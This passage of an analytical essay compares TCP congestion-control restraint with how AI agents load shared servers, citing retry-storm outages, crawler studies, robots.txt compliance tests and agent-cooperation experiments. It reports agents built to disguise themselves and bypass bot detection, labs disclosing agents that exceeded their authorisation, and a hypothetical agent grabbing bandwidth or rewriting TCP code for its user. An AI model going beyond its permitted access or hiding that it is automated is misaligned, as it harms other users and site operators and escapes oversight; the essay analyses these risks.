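Senders have kept some of the 1988 rules and loosened others.

| Rule of 1988 | What became of it | Does it help a sender if others ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Timer that follows the variation in delay, with exponential backoff | Still standard | Yes |
| Slow start | Still standard, but the first burst can be ten packets instead of one | Usually |
| Halving the window after a loss | CUBIC cuts it to 70%, and the first BBR ignored most losses | Not in a shared queue |
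| Adding one packet per round trip | CUBIC and BBR speed up in other ways | No |

The written standard changed less than common practice. *TCP Congestion Control* (Allman, Paxson and Blanton, 2009) still included slow start and congestion avoidance among TCP's four congestion control algorithms, alongside fast retransmit and fast recovery, the later methods of responding to repeated acknowledgements. Linux had already adopted CUBIC by then.

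Compliance was voluntary because whoever controlled a sender's code could have chosen a rule that took more bandwidth and stayed connected. The IETF can't fine anyone, and most routers didn't single out senders that ignored packet losses. The programmers who wrote the software and the companies that distributed it chose restraint, not ordinary users.

### Did restraint pay?

If self-interest explains how senders behaved, they should have kept the rules that helped them whatever others did, and weakened the rules that reduced their throughput.

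The better timer clearly benefited those who installed it. The IETF's *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (1989), usually cited as RFC 1122, reports that when one vendor did so, use of a 9.6 kbit/s line rose from 10% to 90%. If those figures refer to useful data, a 100-kilobyte file would have taken a minute and a half instead of 14 minutes. Slow start also benefited its users, more than doubling the throughput of Jacobson's single test transfer. Neither improvement required anyone else to change their software.

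When an old sender harmed other users, they were often its owner's colleagues. Jacobson noted that the ARPANET allowed eight packets in transit between any two gateways, and that Berkeley Unix's default window was also eight packets. Two simultaneous transfers from Berkeley to MIT could therefore overload the path between them. A university could remove much of this problem for itself by upgrading its own machines.

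Halving the window after a loss is harder to explain this way. Suppose two flows, A and B, both lose packets whenever their windows add up to 40 packets. If both halve their windows, they share the link equally. If A cuts its window only to 70%, A's window eventually varies between 17.5 and 25 packets and B's between 7.5 and 15, so A gets about 65% of the throughput. If B then also cuts only to 70%, they share the link equally again.

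Floyd listed a flow's own performance among the reasons for congestion control, because a sender that slows down may reduce its own packet loss and delay. But she added that senders benefit this way only when few flows share the link or the router schedules each flow separately. When very many flows share a queue, a flow's loss and delay hardly depend on its own rate.

Self-interest therefore explains the timer and slow start well. It also correctly predicts which rule programmers would relax, since CUBIC and BBR both departed from halving. But it doesn't explain why nearly everyone kept halving for more than a decade before that.

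### A few programmers and many defaults

Another explanation is that very few people made the decision. If so, behaviour should change when a major supplier changes its software, and users should keep the default setting even if another would be faster.

Systems Approach argues that Jacobson and Karels's changes spread widely because only a small community maintained the few operating systems that mattered. Commercial suppliers also reused Berkeley's code. The Sun workstations in Jacobson's slow-start test, for example, ran Berkeley's TCP under Sun's own operating system. The IETF's *TCP Slow Start, Congestion Avoidance, Fast Retransmit, and Fast Recovery Algorithms* later referred programmers to a published copy of the Berkeley source code. Anyone who copied that code also got its congestion control, and would have had to do extra work to remove it.

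Many early violations also look more like mistakes than greed. *Known TCP Implementation Problems* (Paxson, 1997) listed faulty TCP software for the IETF, and its first entry was software that began sending without slow start. Programmers who break a rule by accident will often accept a correction, and the document included space for explaining how to fix each fault.

People with little reason to change the default algorithm seem to have been the most likely to keep it. Sarpkaya and colleagues cite an estimate that BBR's share of traffic was about twice its share of popular web sites, so companies that sent a lot of data were apparently much more likely to choose their own algorithm.

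The weakness of this explanation is that a default can spread greedy behavior as easily as restraint. Internet Explorer's users, for example, got six connections per server without asking for them. Having few decision-makers explains why the 1988 rules spread and why users didn't undo them, but it doesn't explain why those decision-makers chose restraint.

### The telephone redialler

Nagle's example of the automatic telephone redialler shows what can happen when users have no such reason for restraint. Setting up a call uses scarce equipment in the exchange even if the call fails, so rapid redialling makes an overload worse. Some countries had to ban the devices.

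Suppose 100 callers are trying to get a phone line, and every attempt has the same chance of getting the next free one. If one caller buys a device that dials ten times as often, that caller's chance is 9.2%, and each of the others has a 0.9% chance. If everyone buys the device, each caller's chance returns to 1%, but the exchange has to handle ten times as many attempts.

Both the redialler and the TCP senders of 1986 responded to overload by trying again too soon. A TCP sender gained nothing by resending a packet that was still waiting in a queue, so a selfish programmer who knew this would have stopped resending so early. The owner of a redialler would have kept redialling even with better information, because a second call may succeed where the first one failed.

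A national authority could ban a type of telephone equipment, though Nagle thought such bans worked only when the authority was strong enough relative to the users. No comparable authority controlled the software on every computer connected to the Internet.

### Standards and reputation

The IETF could define good behaviour but couldn't compel it. Its 1989 requirements stated that a TCP "MUST" implement slow start, congestion avoidance, the new timer and exponential backoff. Applications had to be able to switch off Nagle's method of combining small packets, but slow start applied whether or not they did. A supplier that left out the required algorithms could still sell its software, but couldn't honestly claim that it met the standard.

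The requirements came more than a year after Jacobson published his results, so they can't be why Berkeley adopted the algorithms. They may have influenced suppliers who wrote their own TCP, and they gave critics something definite to cite.

Later documents mainly limited how aggressively senders could transmit. The IETF's *TCP Congestion Control*, an earlier version of the 2009 standard, allowed a sender to be more cautious than the algorithms required but not more aggressive. Floyd's 2000 statement of principles, RFC 2914, applied a similar test to proposed changes. A larger initial window needed the IETF's attention because it could affect everyone, but a method of leaving slow start early didn't. Floyd also accepted alternatives to AIMD if they took no more bandwidth than TCP under comparable conditions. This let designers improve their algorithms without rejecting the principle of restraint.

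She hoped that the standards process would prevent an "arms race" between protocols. If the process worked, we would expect companies to have sought approval before becoming more aggressive, or at least to have changed course when others objected.

The record of voluntary restraint is mixed. Google took its proposal for a ten-packet initial window to the IETF, but released BBR without seeking its approval. Ware and colleagues write that BBR's unfairness and other faults were serious enough for Google to develop versions 2 and 3, and that all Google sites used version 3 by 2025. The IETF requires BBR to coexist better with CUBIC before it will standardise version 3. But CUBIC was in general use for many years before the IETF approved it, and browsers exceeded the two-connection limit while it was still in the standard.

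Reputation also restrains companies only if somebody notices unfair behaviour. Philip and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive to look for it, because they reward engineers for making services faster, not for treating competitors' traffic fairly. Paxson's 1997 list would name a faulty product only if its maker agreed, which probably encouraged cooperation but put little public pressure on anyone. Standards and criticism seem to have slowed the drift towards aggressive sending and sometimes reversed it, mostly where large firms cared about their reputation among engineers.

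### Spare capacity and modest demand

Senders have less to gain from aggression, and do less damage by it, when links have spare capacity. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* (Brown, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this is now normal. The paper hypothesizes that competition between congestion control algorithms (CCAs) is rarely the main influence on how much bandwidth a flow gets.

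Two flows contend, in the sense used here, only if they share part of a path, that part is the bottleneck for both, their packets wait in the same queue, and they last long enough for their congestion control algorithms to matter. A link can therefore be badly congested without contention, for example when thousands of short web transfers overload it.

Brown and colleagues argue that these conditions seldom occur together:

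- Large content companies keep servers close to users and connect directly to access providers, so for much traffic the user's own line is the only likely bottleneck.
- Most flows are so short that they fit in the congestion window and finish before the algorithm limits them.
- Most data is video, which has a maximum useful rate. Even video games streamed from a server need only 20–30 Mbit/s.
- Many providers add capacity early enough to keep their links to other networks below 60–70% full.

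The first point also makes collapse from undelivered packets less likely, because that kind of collapse requires paths with more than one congested link.

But capacity wasn't always plentiful. In 1995, engineers at the router maker Cisco still heard from customers about catastrophic congestion. According to Systems Approach, Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, predicted that year that the growth of the Web would make the Internet collapse. Senders were already following the 1988 rules by then, so later growth in capacity can't be the reason they adopted them.

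Shortages continued after that. Freedom to Tinker (2015), a technology policy blog, describes a 2013 study that found periodic, prolonged congestion between American access networks and the servers of Measurement Lab, which runs public speed tests. In 2014, Netflix's traffic overloaded its connection to Comcast. Brown and colleagues argue that the problem was the total amount of video, not how any one flow behaved, so it wasn't contention. The companies solved it by signing a commercial agreement and adding capacity. These cases show that demand can still outgrow links between networks, even if congestion control has little to do with the cause.

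### Limits imposed by providers

Providers can also isolate customers from one another, as the section on routers described, so that one customer's greed doesn't harm the others. Customers who can't exceed the rate they subscribe to have little to gain by crowding out their neighbours. Providers have a commercial reason to impose such limits. American providers offer three to 11 plans at $20 to $120 a month, and customers would have less reason to buy a faster plan if the cheapest one had no rate limit.

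Brown and colleagues cite a study that found providers dropping traffic above a set rate on 7% of measured paths. That figure leaves out providers that queue the excess traffic instead, which is harder to detect. Cellular networks routinely isolate users from one another.

Isolation explains the lack of harm better than it explains restraint. If a sender can't harm other senders, its owner has less reason to restrain it, and Brown and colleagues think companies have responded by developing more aggressive proprietary algorithms. Floyd had already written in 2000 that separate scheduling of flows at every congested link would make it unnecessary for algorithms to be compatible with TCP, but she also warned that such scheduling couldn't be relied on to prevent collapse.

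### A test with nearly 10,000 flows

Brown and colleagues looked for contention in speed tests that users ran through Measurement Lab in June 2023. They removed flows that probably hadn't experienced contention, then checked whether the throughput of the remaining flows changed during the test, as it might if another flow started or stopped.

| Flows in the sample | Number |
|---|---|
| Too few measurements to analyse | 5,761 |
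| Limited by the application or the receiver | 4,008 |
| Probably on a cellular link | 90 |
| Remaining | 35 |
| Total | 9,894 |

(The paper also gives the total as 9,984, but the categories add up to 9,894.) The remaining 35 flows are 0.4% of the sample, or 0.8% of those with enough measurements. Most of them had few changes in throughput.

The filters may have removed some real contention. Brown and colleagues excluded any flow that the application or receiver had limited, even briefly. They also had no direct record of which flows were cellular, so they removed any whose round-trip time had varied by at least 100 milliseconds. Two flows competing in the large buffer of a home modem can easily cause that much variation. The sample still supports the view that contention is uncommon, but the 35 flows aren't a reliable estimate of how uncommon.

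Brown and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Many flows changed speed at least once, and the data couldn't show whether another flow was responsible. The tests used only CUBIC and BBR, so they couldn't show what a more aggressive algorithm would have gained. The researchers don't claim that contention never happens, since two long downloads on one home line will cause it. They also leave open what happens on very slow connections in poorer regions, where earlier research had found that timeouts could starve some flows for about 20 seconds at a time.

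One proposed test for whether flows compete for bandwidth uses a flow that repeatedly raises and lowers its own rate. If other traffic speeds up when the test flow slows down, the two are competing. On an emulated link, this method distinguished long Reno and BBR flows from video, short transfers and a constant stream. It had not yet been tried across the Internet when it was proposed.

In 2024, Philip and colleagues ran live tests that forced services to share a link. The unequal results show that the choice of algorithm and the design of the service still matter when services compete for capacity. The tests used 50 Mbit/s to represent a typical country's broadband and 8 Mbit/s to represent the slowest tenth of countries. The most demanding video service tested used at most 14 Mbit/s, so three such streams fit on the faster link, but one can fill the slower link. Spare capacity is therefore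 a much better explanation for lasting restraint in some countries than in others.

### Conditions that could lapse

The retransmission timer is the restraint that senders have the most secure reason to keep. As long as a duplicate packet is worthless to its sender, resending too early wastes the sender's resources as well as everyone else's. Senders lose this reason to wait if each new attempt has its own chance of success, as each call did for people with redialling telephones.

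The small group of programmers has already lost some of its control, because the operating system's default congestion control doesn't apply to QUIC traffic. Floyd thought that a few cheating computers posed little danger to the Internet, because it combines so many flows, and that the real risk was that cheating software would be widely deployed. A large company can now deploy such software widely with one update.

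Spare capacity lasts only while somebody keeps paying for it and demand grows more slowly than supply. Brown and colleagues expect capacity to stay ahead because link speeds are still rising faster than applications' needs. Their argument relies heavily on video, which needs no more bandwidth once it reaches the highest picture quality. Software that could always use more data would have no such limit.

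Isolation depends on decisions by providers, who seldom publish the details, and it usually doesn't separate programs in the same home. Brown and colleagues suggest that if their hypothesis is right, designers should give less priority to fairness and concentrate on links whose speed varies. That would be reasonable on an isolated link, but if the resulting flows later met in a shared queue, their senders would lack the restraint that protected the Internet before isolation was common.

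## How AI agents load shared servers and networks

When an AI agent fetches a web page, it normally uses the operating system's TCP or a standard QUIC library, as a browser would. Both send data more slowly when a link is congested, whatever the agent is trying to do. Agents don't choose their own sending rate, except in a few experiments such as the one in which a language model set the congestion window.

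An agent's program determines how many requests it makes, how many it has open at once and how soon it repeats a failed one. No common rule governs these choices the way the 1988 congestion control rules govern packets. An overloaded server can return an error code such as 429 ("too many requests") and specify how long the client should wait, but the client can ignore this, as some hosts ignored Source Quench messages.

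A server often runs out of processing time or database connections before its network link runs out of capacity. A request that fits in one packet can start a long database search or occupy a graphics processor for several seconds. If the packets all arrive promptly, TCP's congestion control does not slow the sender, however overloaded the server is.

An agent that waits for each answer before making its next request slows down when the server does, much as a TCP sender with a full window waits for acknowledgements. But its owner can get around this limit by running more agents at once.

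### Retry storms

A retry storm is congestion collapse at the level of requests. When a server slows down, its clients time out and resend their requests, and the server uses its capacity on requests the clients have already abandoned.

Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and receives 90 new ones. Each client waits two seconds for an answer and then repeats its request, up to three times. The server works through requests in order of arrival and can't detect when a client has given up.

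Now a fault stops the server for ten seconds. Every request fails, so each new task soon produces four requests. By the time the server restarts, 360 requests are arriving every second and 2,520 are waiting. A request at the back of the queue will wait 25 seconds, but its client times out after two. The server runs at full capacity, but all its answers come too late, so the clients keep using all their retries and the queue keeps growing.

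Without retries, the same fault would have left 900 requests in the queue, and the server would have been responding on time again after 70 seconds. Retries keep the queue from shrinking until new requests fall below 25 a second, although the server handled 90 a second before the fault.

The storm lasts because failed requests use up the server's capacity. If the server could refuse the excess immediately, using almost none of that capacity, it would still complete 100 requests a second. That is more than the 90 new requests arriving each second, so the storm would end.

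The usual remedy is for clients to use exponential backoff, as in TCP, with a random delay added. Without the random delay, clients that failed together would all retry together. If 100 clients each retry at a random moment in the next eight seconds, the server gets about 12 requests a second instead of 100 at once.

Backoff spreads retries out but doesn't reduce their number. If 90 new tasks keep arriving every second and all of them fail, each still eventually produces four requests. A retry budget limits the number of retries. If clients may send only one retry for every ten new requests, the load in this example can't exceed 99 requests a second.

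### GitHub in August 2026

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had a retry storm on 17 August 2026. *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (GitHub, 2026) explains that traffic reached a new peak and a component in one data centre failed to scale with it. Errors in Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, then caused client software to retry in a loop.

Pulsetic's *GitHub Status · History · Incident #6470*, a copy of GitHub's status entry, reports that traffic to the service that issues Copilot's access tokens rose from a normal 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. The increase was roughly tenfold, compared with fourfold in the example above, because one failed operation could generate many extra requests. A shortage of capacity started the outage, and retries prolonged it to more than seven and a half hours. Engineers had to cut back retries, block requests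 to the service and then readmit them gradually.

In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) describes a similar problem on 6 August. Machines that run automated jobs got stuck retrying jobs that were no longer valid, and the backlog of real work grew. GitHub has since begun applying retry limits and retry budgets between its services. It also plans a "circuit breaker" that automatically throttles incoming jobs when a database is under stress.

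In April, GitHub (2026) said that it had to design for 30 times its current scale, mainly because software development by agents was growing rapidly. The previous October, it had planned for a tenfold increase. Monthly commits (saved sets of changes to code) then rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August. But GitHub doesn't say in these accounts what share of its traffic comes from agents, and it attributes the August retries to faults in client software, not to decisions by language models.

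### Crawlers on Wikimedia's servers

AI companies collect training data with crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages in bulk. Most crawlers aren't agents in the sense used here, because they follow links by fixed rules, but they are still evidence of how AI companies' software treats other people's servers.

In March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced limits on how often programs may query its sites. In the announcement, reproduced in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), the foundation said automated requests had risen significantly since 2024 and were still causing "unsustainable load". About 33% of requests to Wikimedia's APIs, the interfaces it provides for programs, came from senders who didn't identify themselves. The first limits took effect that month, according to a message on Wikitech-l (2026), a mailing list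 for Wikimedia's developers.

In slides presented at a 2025 IETF meeting, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that bandwidth had grown 50% since January 2024 and attributed the growth largely to bots. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, apply the 50% figure to multimedia downloads only. They also report that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, which means bots caused about three and a half times as much of that traffic per page view as people did.

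The difference comes from caching. When many people read about the same event, servers near them already hold copies of the page, so Wikimedia can absorb the surge. Crawlers also fetch pages that hardly anyone reads, and those requests have to go to the main data centres. A crawler can follow TCP fully and still put this load on the data centres, because TCP responds to congestion on the network path, not to the work servers do to deliver each page.

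The figure for bots' share of page views may be too low. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that many bots posed as human visitors in May and June 2025, and the Wikimedia Foundation found them only when it analysed its traffic again.

### Traffic inside a multi-agent system

Agents also send requests to one another and to the language models they run on. Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems*, measured this traffic for groups of four agents working on a task under an orchestrating program. All the agents used one small language model on a shared server. The researchers compared three ways of organising the discussion and ran each 500 times:

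| | One at a time | One proposes, the rest review together | Everyone messages everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model requests per task | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Duration (seconds) | 81 | 105 | 32 |
| Gaps between requests under 50 milliseconds | 0% | 55% | 38% |
| Most requests open at once | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Average data rate (bytes a second) | 617 | 768 | 1,090 |

The first two arrangements sent requests at almost the same average rate, but in the second, more than half of the requests came in bursts. An operator who planned capacity from the average alone would miss the bursts. They come from how the program coordinates the agents, so they would occur even if users submitted tasks at a constant rate.

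Even the highest peak data rate, about 1,480 bytes a second, would have fitted on a 56 kbit/s ARPANET line of 1986. The average request and its answer totalled at most 5.3 kilobytes, well within the ten packets that a new connection may send in its first round trip. TCP's congestion control would hardly ever have slowed this traffic, although each request kept the model's server busy for several seconds.

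The test ran entirely on one machine rather than a real network, and the machine had enough capacity to avoid overload, so the results show how agents produce load but not how they respond to congestion. Lamagna and colleagues also left out web searches and other tools, which would add a different kind of traffic.

### AIMD in front of a model

On 15 April 2026, researchers started 11 coding agents that shared one account with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Three of the agents failed when their connections broke or a server returned an error, wasting about 135,000 tokens (the units of text that models process). *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the service had enough capacity and that all 11 agents would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

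HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the model's API. It limits how many requests are open at once, and it adjusts this limit by AIMD:

- if the average response time is within a target, raise the limit by 0.5;
- if it is above the target, or a request fails, halve the limit.

With a maximum of five requests, one failure cuts the limit to 2.5, and five good updates restore it. HiveMind also retries failed requests using exponential backoff with a random delay. If at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, it stops sending for ten seconds and then tries a single request.

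Agyemang and colleagues tested it on a simulated API with limits on requests per minute:

| Simulated agents | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 100% | 0% |
| 11, with random errors added | 73% | 18% |

AIMD contributed little to this improvement. When the researchers switched off one part of HiveMind at a time in the 11-agent test, one agent failed without AIMD and seven failed without retries. None failed with every part on, but two had failed in the same scenario in the main test, so removing AIMD changed the number of failures by less than rerunning the complete system did.

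The comparison also favors HiveMind because a simulated agent without it gave up at the first error it couldn't recover from. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents that retry on their own would all do so at once and hit the limit again, but they didn't include such agents in these tests. Their only tests with real models used two local servers, where nearly every agent succeeded with or without HiveMind.

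All the agents behind HiveMind also work for the same user. The user loses nothing if one agent waits so that another can finish, so HiveMind doesn't face the conflict of interest between strangers who share a link. If two users shared a server and only one ran HiveMind, HiveMind would cut that user's requests whenever responses slowed down, and the other user could take the freed capacity.

### What language models choose when interests conflict

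Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied that conflict in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Their opening example is an API that many people's assistants share and that slows down for everyone when each assistant uses it heavily. To simplify the problem, they asked small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write strategies for three 20-round games.

In each round, a player either cooperates or puts itself first. The game closest to a shared server involves a common stock, such as a forest. A restrained player takes half as much as a greedy one, and the stock regrows from what remains. The stock never declines if everyone is restrained, but nothing is left after the first round if everyone is greedy in it.

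The researchers told each model to favour either the group or its own user, and had it write its strategy as a short program. They collected 9,216 programs and tested them in groups of up to 256. All the models did worse as the proportion of selfish programs grew. In the common-stock game, the group-minded programs from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did well together in groups of every size. In groups of 64, Google's got only about halfway from the lowest possible welfare to the highest, even with no selfish programs.

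Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy another user's model and instruction. The chance of copying ranged from 27% to 73% and was higher the better the other user had done. In the table, 0% welfare is the worst possible total result for a group and 100% is the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
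| Contributions double and everyone shares them | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Everyone benefits if at least half contribute | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common stock | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Large groups do worse for much the same reason as in the earlier model of selfish senders. In the first game, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative players, who then do well enough that others copy them.

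The simulation leaves out much of what happens on a real network. The players have only two choices, can't communicate, and see only how many others cooperated in the last round. No server slows down players who take too much. Willis and colleagues supplied the selfish and group-minded instructions, so the results don't show what people would ask their assistants to do. They also assume that users switch to whatever works better for them, but most BitTorrent users kept the default software even when a greedier program would have been faster.

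In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four language-model agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with limited capacity. With four agents and room for two, larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with the 31.25% expected if each agent had tossed a coin. The runs differed in more than model size, and the game had no queues, retries or throttling, so these rates can't predict how often agents would overload a real server.

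## The argument from TCP to AI agents, premise by premise

The Internet's record would be a reason to expect restraint from AI agents if this argument held:

1. Machines with competing owners kept a cooperative rule without enforcement.
2. Identifiable conditions made this possible.
3. AI agents meet those conditions.
4. Therefore, we can expect AI agents to keep such rules.

### Who kept the rule?

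Programmers, not the TCP senders themselves, chose to cooperate, and a sender would have run more aggressive code just as reliably. On this view, the Internet's record is evidence about a small group of engineers and offers little evidence about machines that make their own choices.

One reply is that developers can build restraint into agents too, for example by limiting retries in ordinary code that the language model can't change. But this changes the premise to one about programmers with competing employers, who put a cooperative rule into their machines and mostly left it there, though CUBIC and BBR loosened it. The precedent then supports a forecast about the companies that build agents, and about the agents themselves only where those companies have fixed the behaviour in advance.

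It is also less clear which people answer for an agent. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent shops in users' Amazon accounts. In August 2026, an appeals court overturned an injunction against Comet. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), the judges called the agent "a tool, not a person" under the federal hacking law and found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

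The ruling concerns computer-access laws, and Amazon can still make other claims, such as breach of contract. But engineers dealt with misbehaving TCP software by putting pressure on the suppliers who wrote it. If the law focuses on the user instead, developers have less reason to restrain their agents.

### Conditions inferred from one network

The explanations for TCP's record were worked out afterwards, from a single network. Several favourable conditions held at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

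Most BitTorrent users kept the standard program when a greedier one was faster, which suggests that defaults matter. But having few makers and fixed defaults evidently wasn't enough to keep browsers within the two-connection limit when exceeding it made pages load noticeably faster. A missing condition is still a reason to worry, but meeting all the conditions wouldn't guarantee restraint.

### Do agents meet the conditions?

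| Condition | TCP | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Few implementers | A few operating systems, many with code from Berkeley | A few companies make the leading models, but anyone can write a program around one |
| Fixed defaults | Part of the operating system, and users seldom changed them | Depend on the model, the program and the user's instructions |
| Shared congestion signal | Packet loss | Each site sets its own limits and error messages |
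| Cheap compliance | A few lines of code and some lost throughput | Cheap if the rule asks the agent to wait, expensive if it denies access |
| Identifiable senders | An address in each packet and a known supplier to complain to | Many agents look like ordinary browsers |

The program around the model usually controls retries and connections, so the number of companies making models matters less than it seems. A company that runs its model on its own servers could still limit how fast an agent works, because the agent needs the model for each step. The company can't do this when users run the model on their own machines.

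Defaults also vary between models, even when the instruction is the same. In the common-stock game of Willis and colleagues, the group-minded strategies from OpenAI's model held back in 67% of the situations tested, compared with 33% for those from Google's model.

Packet loss is a crude signal of congestion, but it reaches sends on any full link, and they have to resend the lost data. An AI agent often can't tell why a web page loads slowly. The server may be overloaded, the request may need a lot of work, or the site may be slowing down bots on purpose.

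Agents differ most from TCP in identification. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) examined six popular web agents and found that all the open-source ones have features for hiding that they are automated. Two of these are advertised as able to bypass bot detection.

Agents that honestly declare themselves can lose access to websites. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchants' sites with a simple bot and an automated browser, both of which declared what they were. At 105 sites (19%), neither could read the home page. Among the 35 travel sites, the figure was 43%. Some of these sites may also turn away automated visitors that don't declare themselves, so the figures don't measure exactly how much access agents lose by declaring themselves.

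### Many copies of a few models

If millions of agents use the same few models and programs, a single update from one company can change how a large number of them behave. A default, good or bad, could spread much faster than the 1988 repair did. If it were bad, the agents using it would make the same mistake at the same time.

Agents can overload a server even when they follow its instructions. Suppose an overloaded server tells 10,000 agents to retry in 60 seconds, and they then all retry simultaneously. If the server answers 100 requests a second and the agents give up after two seconds, it answers only 200 requests in time. The usual remedy is to add a random delay, which would have to spread the requests over about 100 seconds for the server to keep up.

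Agents that run on the same model may also find it hard to take turns, because they tend to reason alike. In Mori and Johnson's game, agents overloaded the shared resource more often than they would have by tossing coins. Similar reasoning could explain this, but so could a general tendency to use the resource.

### When the sender can revise its strategy

A standard TCP sender may reduce its throughput thousands of times a day without ever trying another rule. An agent can notice that using a second account or a different browser name got it a faster answer, and do the same again. Its restraint therefore depends on each of these decisions as well as on the programmer's original one.

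If an agent had an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule each time the rule got in its way, it would have a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 100 such occasions. An agent that keeps notes on what worked could then keep breaking it.

Willis and colleagues used fixed programs partly because developers can read and test them before release. They didn't study agents that revise their strategies during play, leaving those for future work. AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do, so developers can't rely on instructions alone to keep agents within limits.

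An agent's ability to revise its behavior can also help. The faulty host that flooded the ARPANET in 1983 ignored requests to slow down. An agent can read an unfamiliar notice, work out that a server is overloaded and postpone its task, without anyone updating its software. Developers could keep this advantage by capping the agent's requests with a separate program and leaving the agent free to slow down. The IETF's TCP standard similarly allowed senders to go slower than its algorithms permitted, but not faster.

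### A large download

Suppose a user tells an agent to download a nine-gigabyte file as quickly as possible and gives it full control of the computer. As in the earlier example of parallel connections, the bottleneck is a 100 Mbit/s link that nine other users are keeping busy with one connection each. The agent has several options:

- **Keep one connection.** The download takes two hours.
- **Open ten connections.** The download takes 23 minutes, and the other users' rates fall by nearly half.
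- **Switch the computer from CUBIC to BBR.** This doesn't help, because the server is the sender.
- **Enlarge the receive buffer.** This helps if the buffer was too small to fill the path, and it breaks no rule.
- **Rewrite the computer's TCP code to acknowledge data early.** This can make the server send faster, but it breaks the protocol.

The user asked for speed and didn't mention anyone else. The agent can measure how much faster ten connections are, but it can't directly observe what other users lose. Download managers have long opened several connections at once, which harms nobody on an idle link. Most agents would probably do the same unless told to keep to one connection.

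A person with a download manager can do the same thing, as a defender of the argument could point out. But most people leave default settings alone, partly because changing them takes knowledge and effort, and an agent can supply both. A capable agent might even be able to rewrite TCP code, which was never practical for ordinary users. If all ten users had agents that each opened ten connections, each download would take about two hours again, and the link would lose more packets.

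A developer could cap the number of connections an agent may open to one server. But each developer could also raise its cap to make its agent look faster than its rivals, as browser makers could before 2008.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

Existing rules for crawlers and agents give some evidence on whether such software complies when nobody enforces them. The oldest is robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages that particular bots may or may not fetch. It dates from 1994, and the IETF standardised it in 2022 as RFC 9309. It is a cooperative solution in Nagle's sense, because each bot's operator decides whether the bot checks and obeys the file.

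In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues tested three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on a busy university site, for two weeks each. They first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then asked most bots to visit only one section, and finally asked most bots to stay away entirely. Eight bots, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two versions. The table gives the percentage of each bot's behaviour that complied.

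| Bot | Owner promised to obey robots.txt | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Stay away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Average for all bots | | 62% | 31% | 26% |

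The averages suggest that bots comply more when they lose less by complying, since waiting only slows a crawler, while staying away denies it all the content. The 62% overstates obedience, though, because many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before the site asked them to. GPTBot fits the pattern badly, since it fully obeyed the strictest rule. An impostor using a bot's name could have lowered that bot's score, and the test covered only one site. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites another study in which the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt.

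The standard doesn't limit how fast a bot may make requests, so a crawler can obey every official rule in the file and still overload a server. The 30-second delay that Kim and colleagues tested is a common but unofficial addition to the protocol.

Site owners can now enforce their requests through Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many web sites. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, reports that Cloudflare writes customers' robots.txt files from their settings and enforces them by blocking crawlers. For new sites since 15 September 2026, it has also blocked agents by default on pages with ads, as Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced.

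This is closer to Nagle's authoritarian class, although each site's owner can change the setting. Sites that depend on advertising have an obvious reason to support it, but it burdens people who use agents to compare products. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* points out that site owners can block agents but have no way yet to ask them to stay away.

### Telling clients to wait

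A 429 error response can include a Retry-After header, which specifies how long the client should wait before retrying. If the server does nothing else, this rule also depends on the client's cooperation.

If the server refuses requests at random, a client that sends more requests gets more answers, just as a sender that sends more packets gets more of them through a router's single queue. A separate limit for each client removes that advantage. This is a market solution in Nagle's sense, because a client gains nothing by breaking the rule. But a client can still get more by posing as several clients, much as a user can with per-flow queues by opening several flows.

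Operators of busy services, such as Wikimedia, support limits on requests. Nobody seems to oppose the 429 response itself, but some clients ignore it or evade it by hiding which requests are theirs.

### Signing requests

Bots normally identify themselves by name, and anyone can use another bot's name. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, an IETF draft of September 2026, Meunier and Major propose a signature that a server can check:

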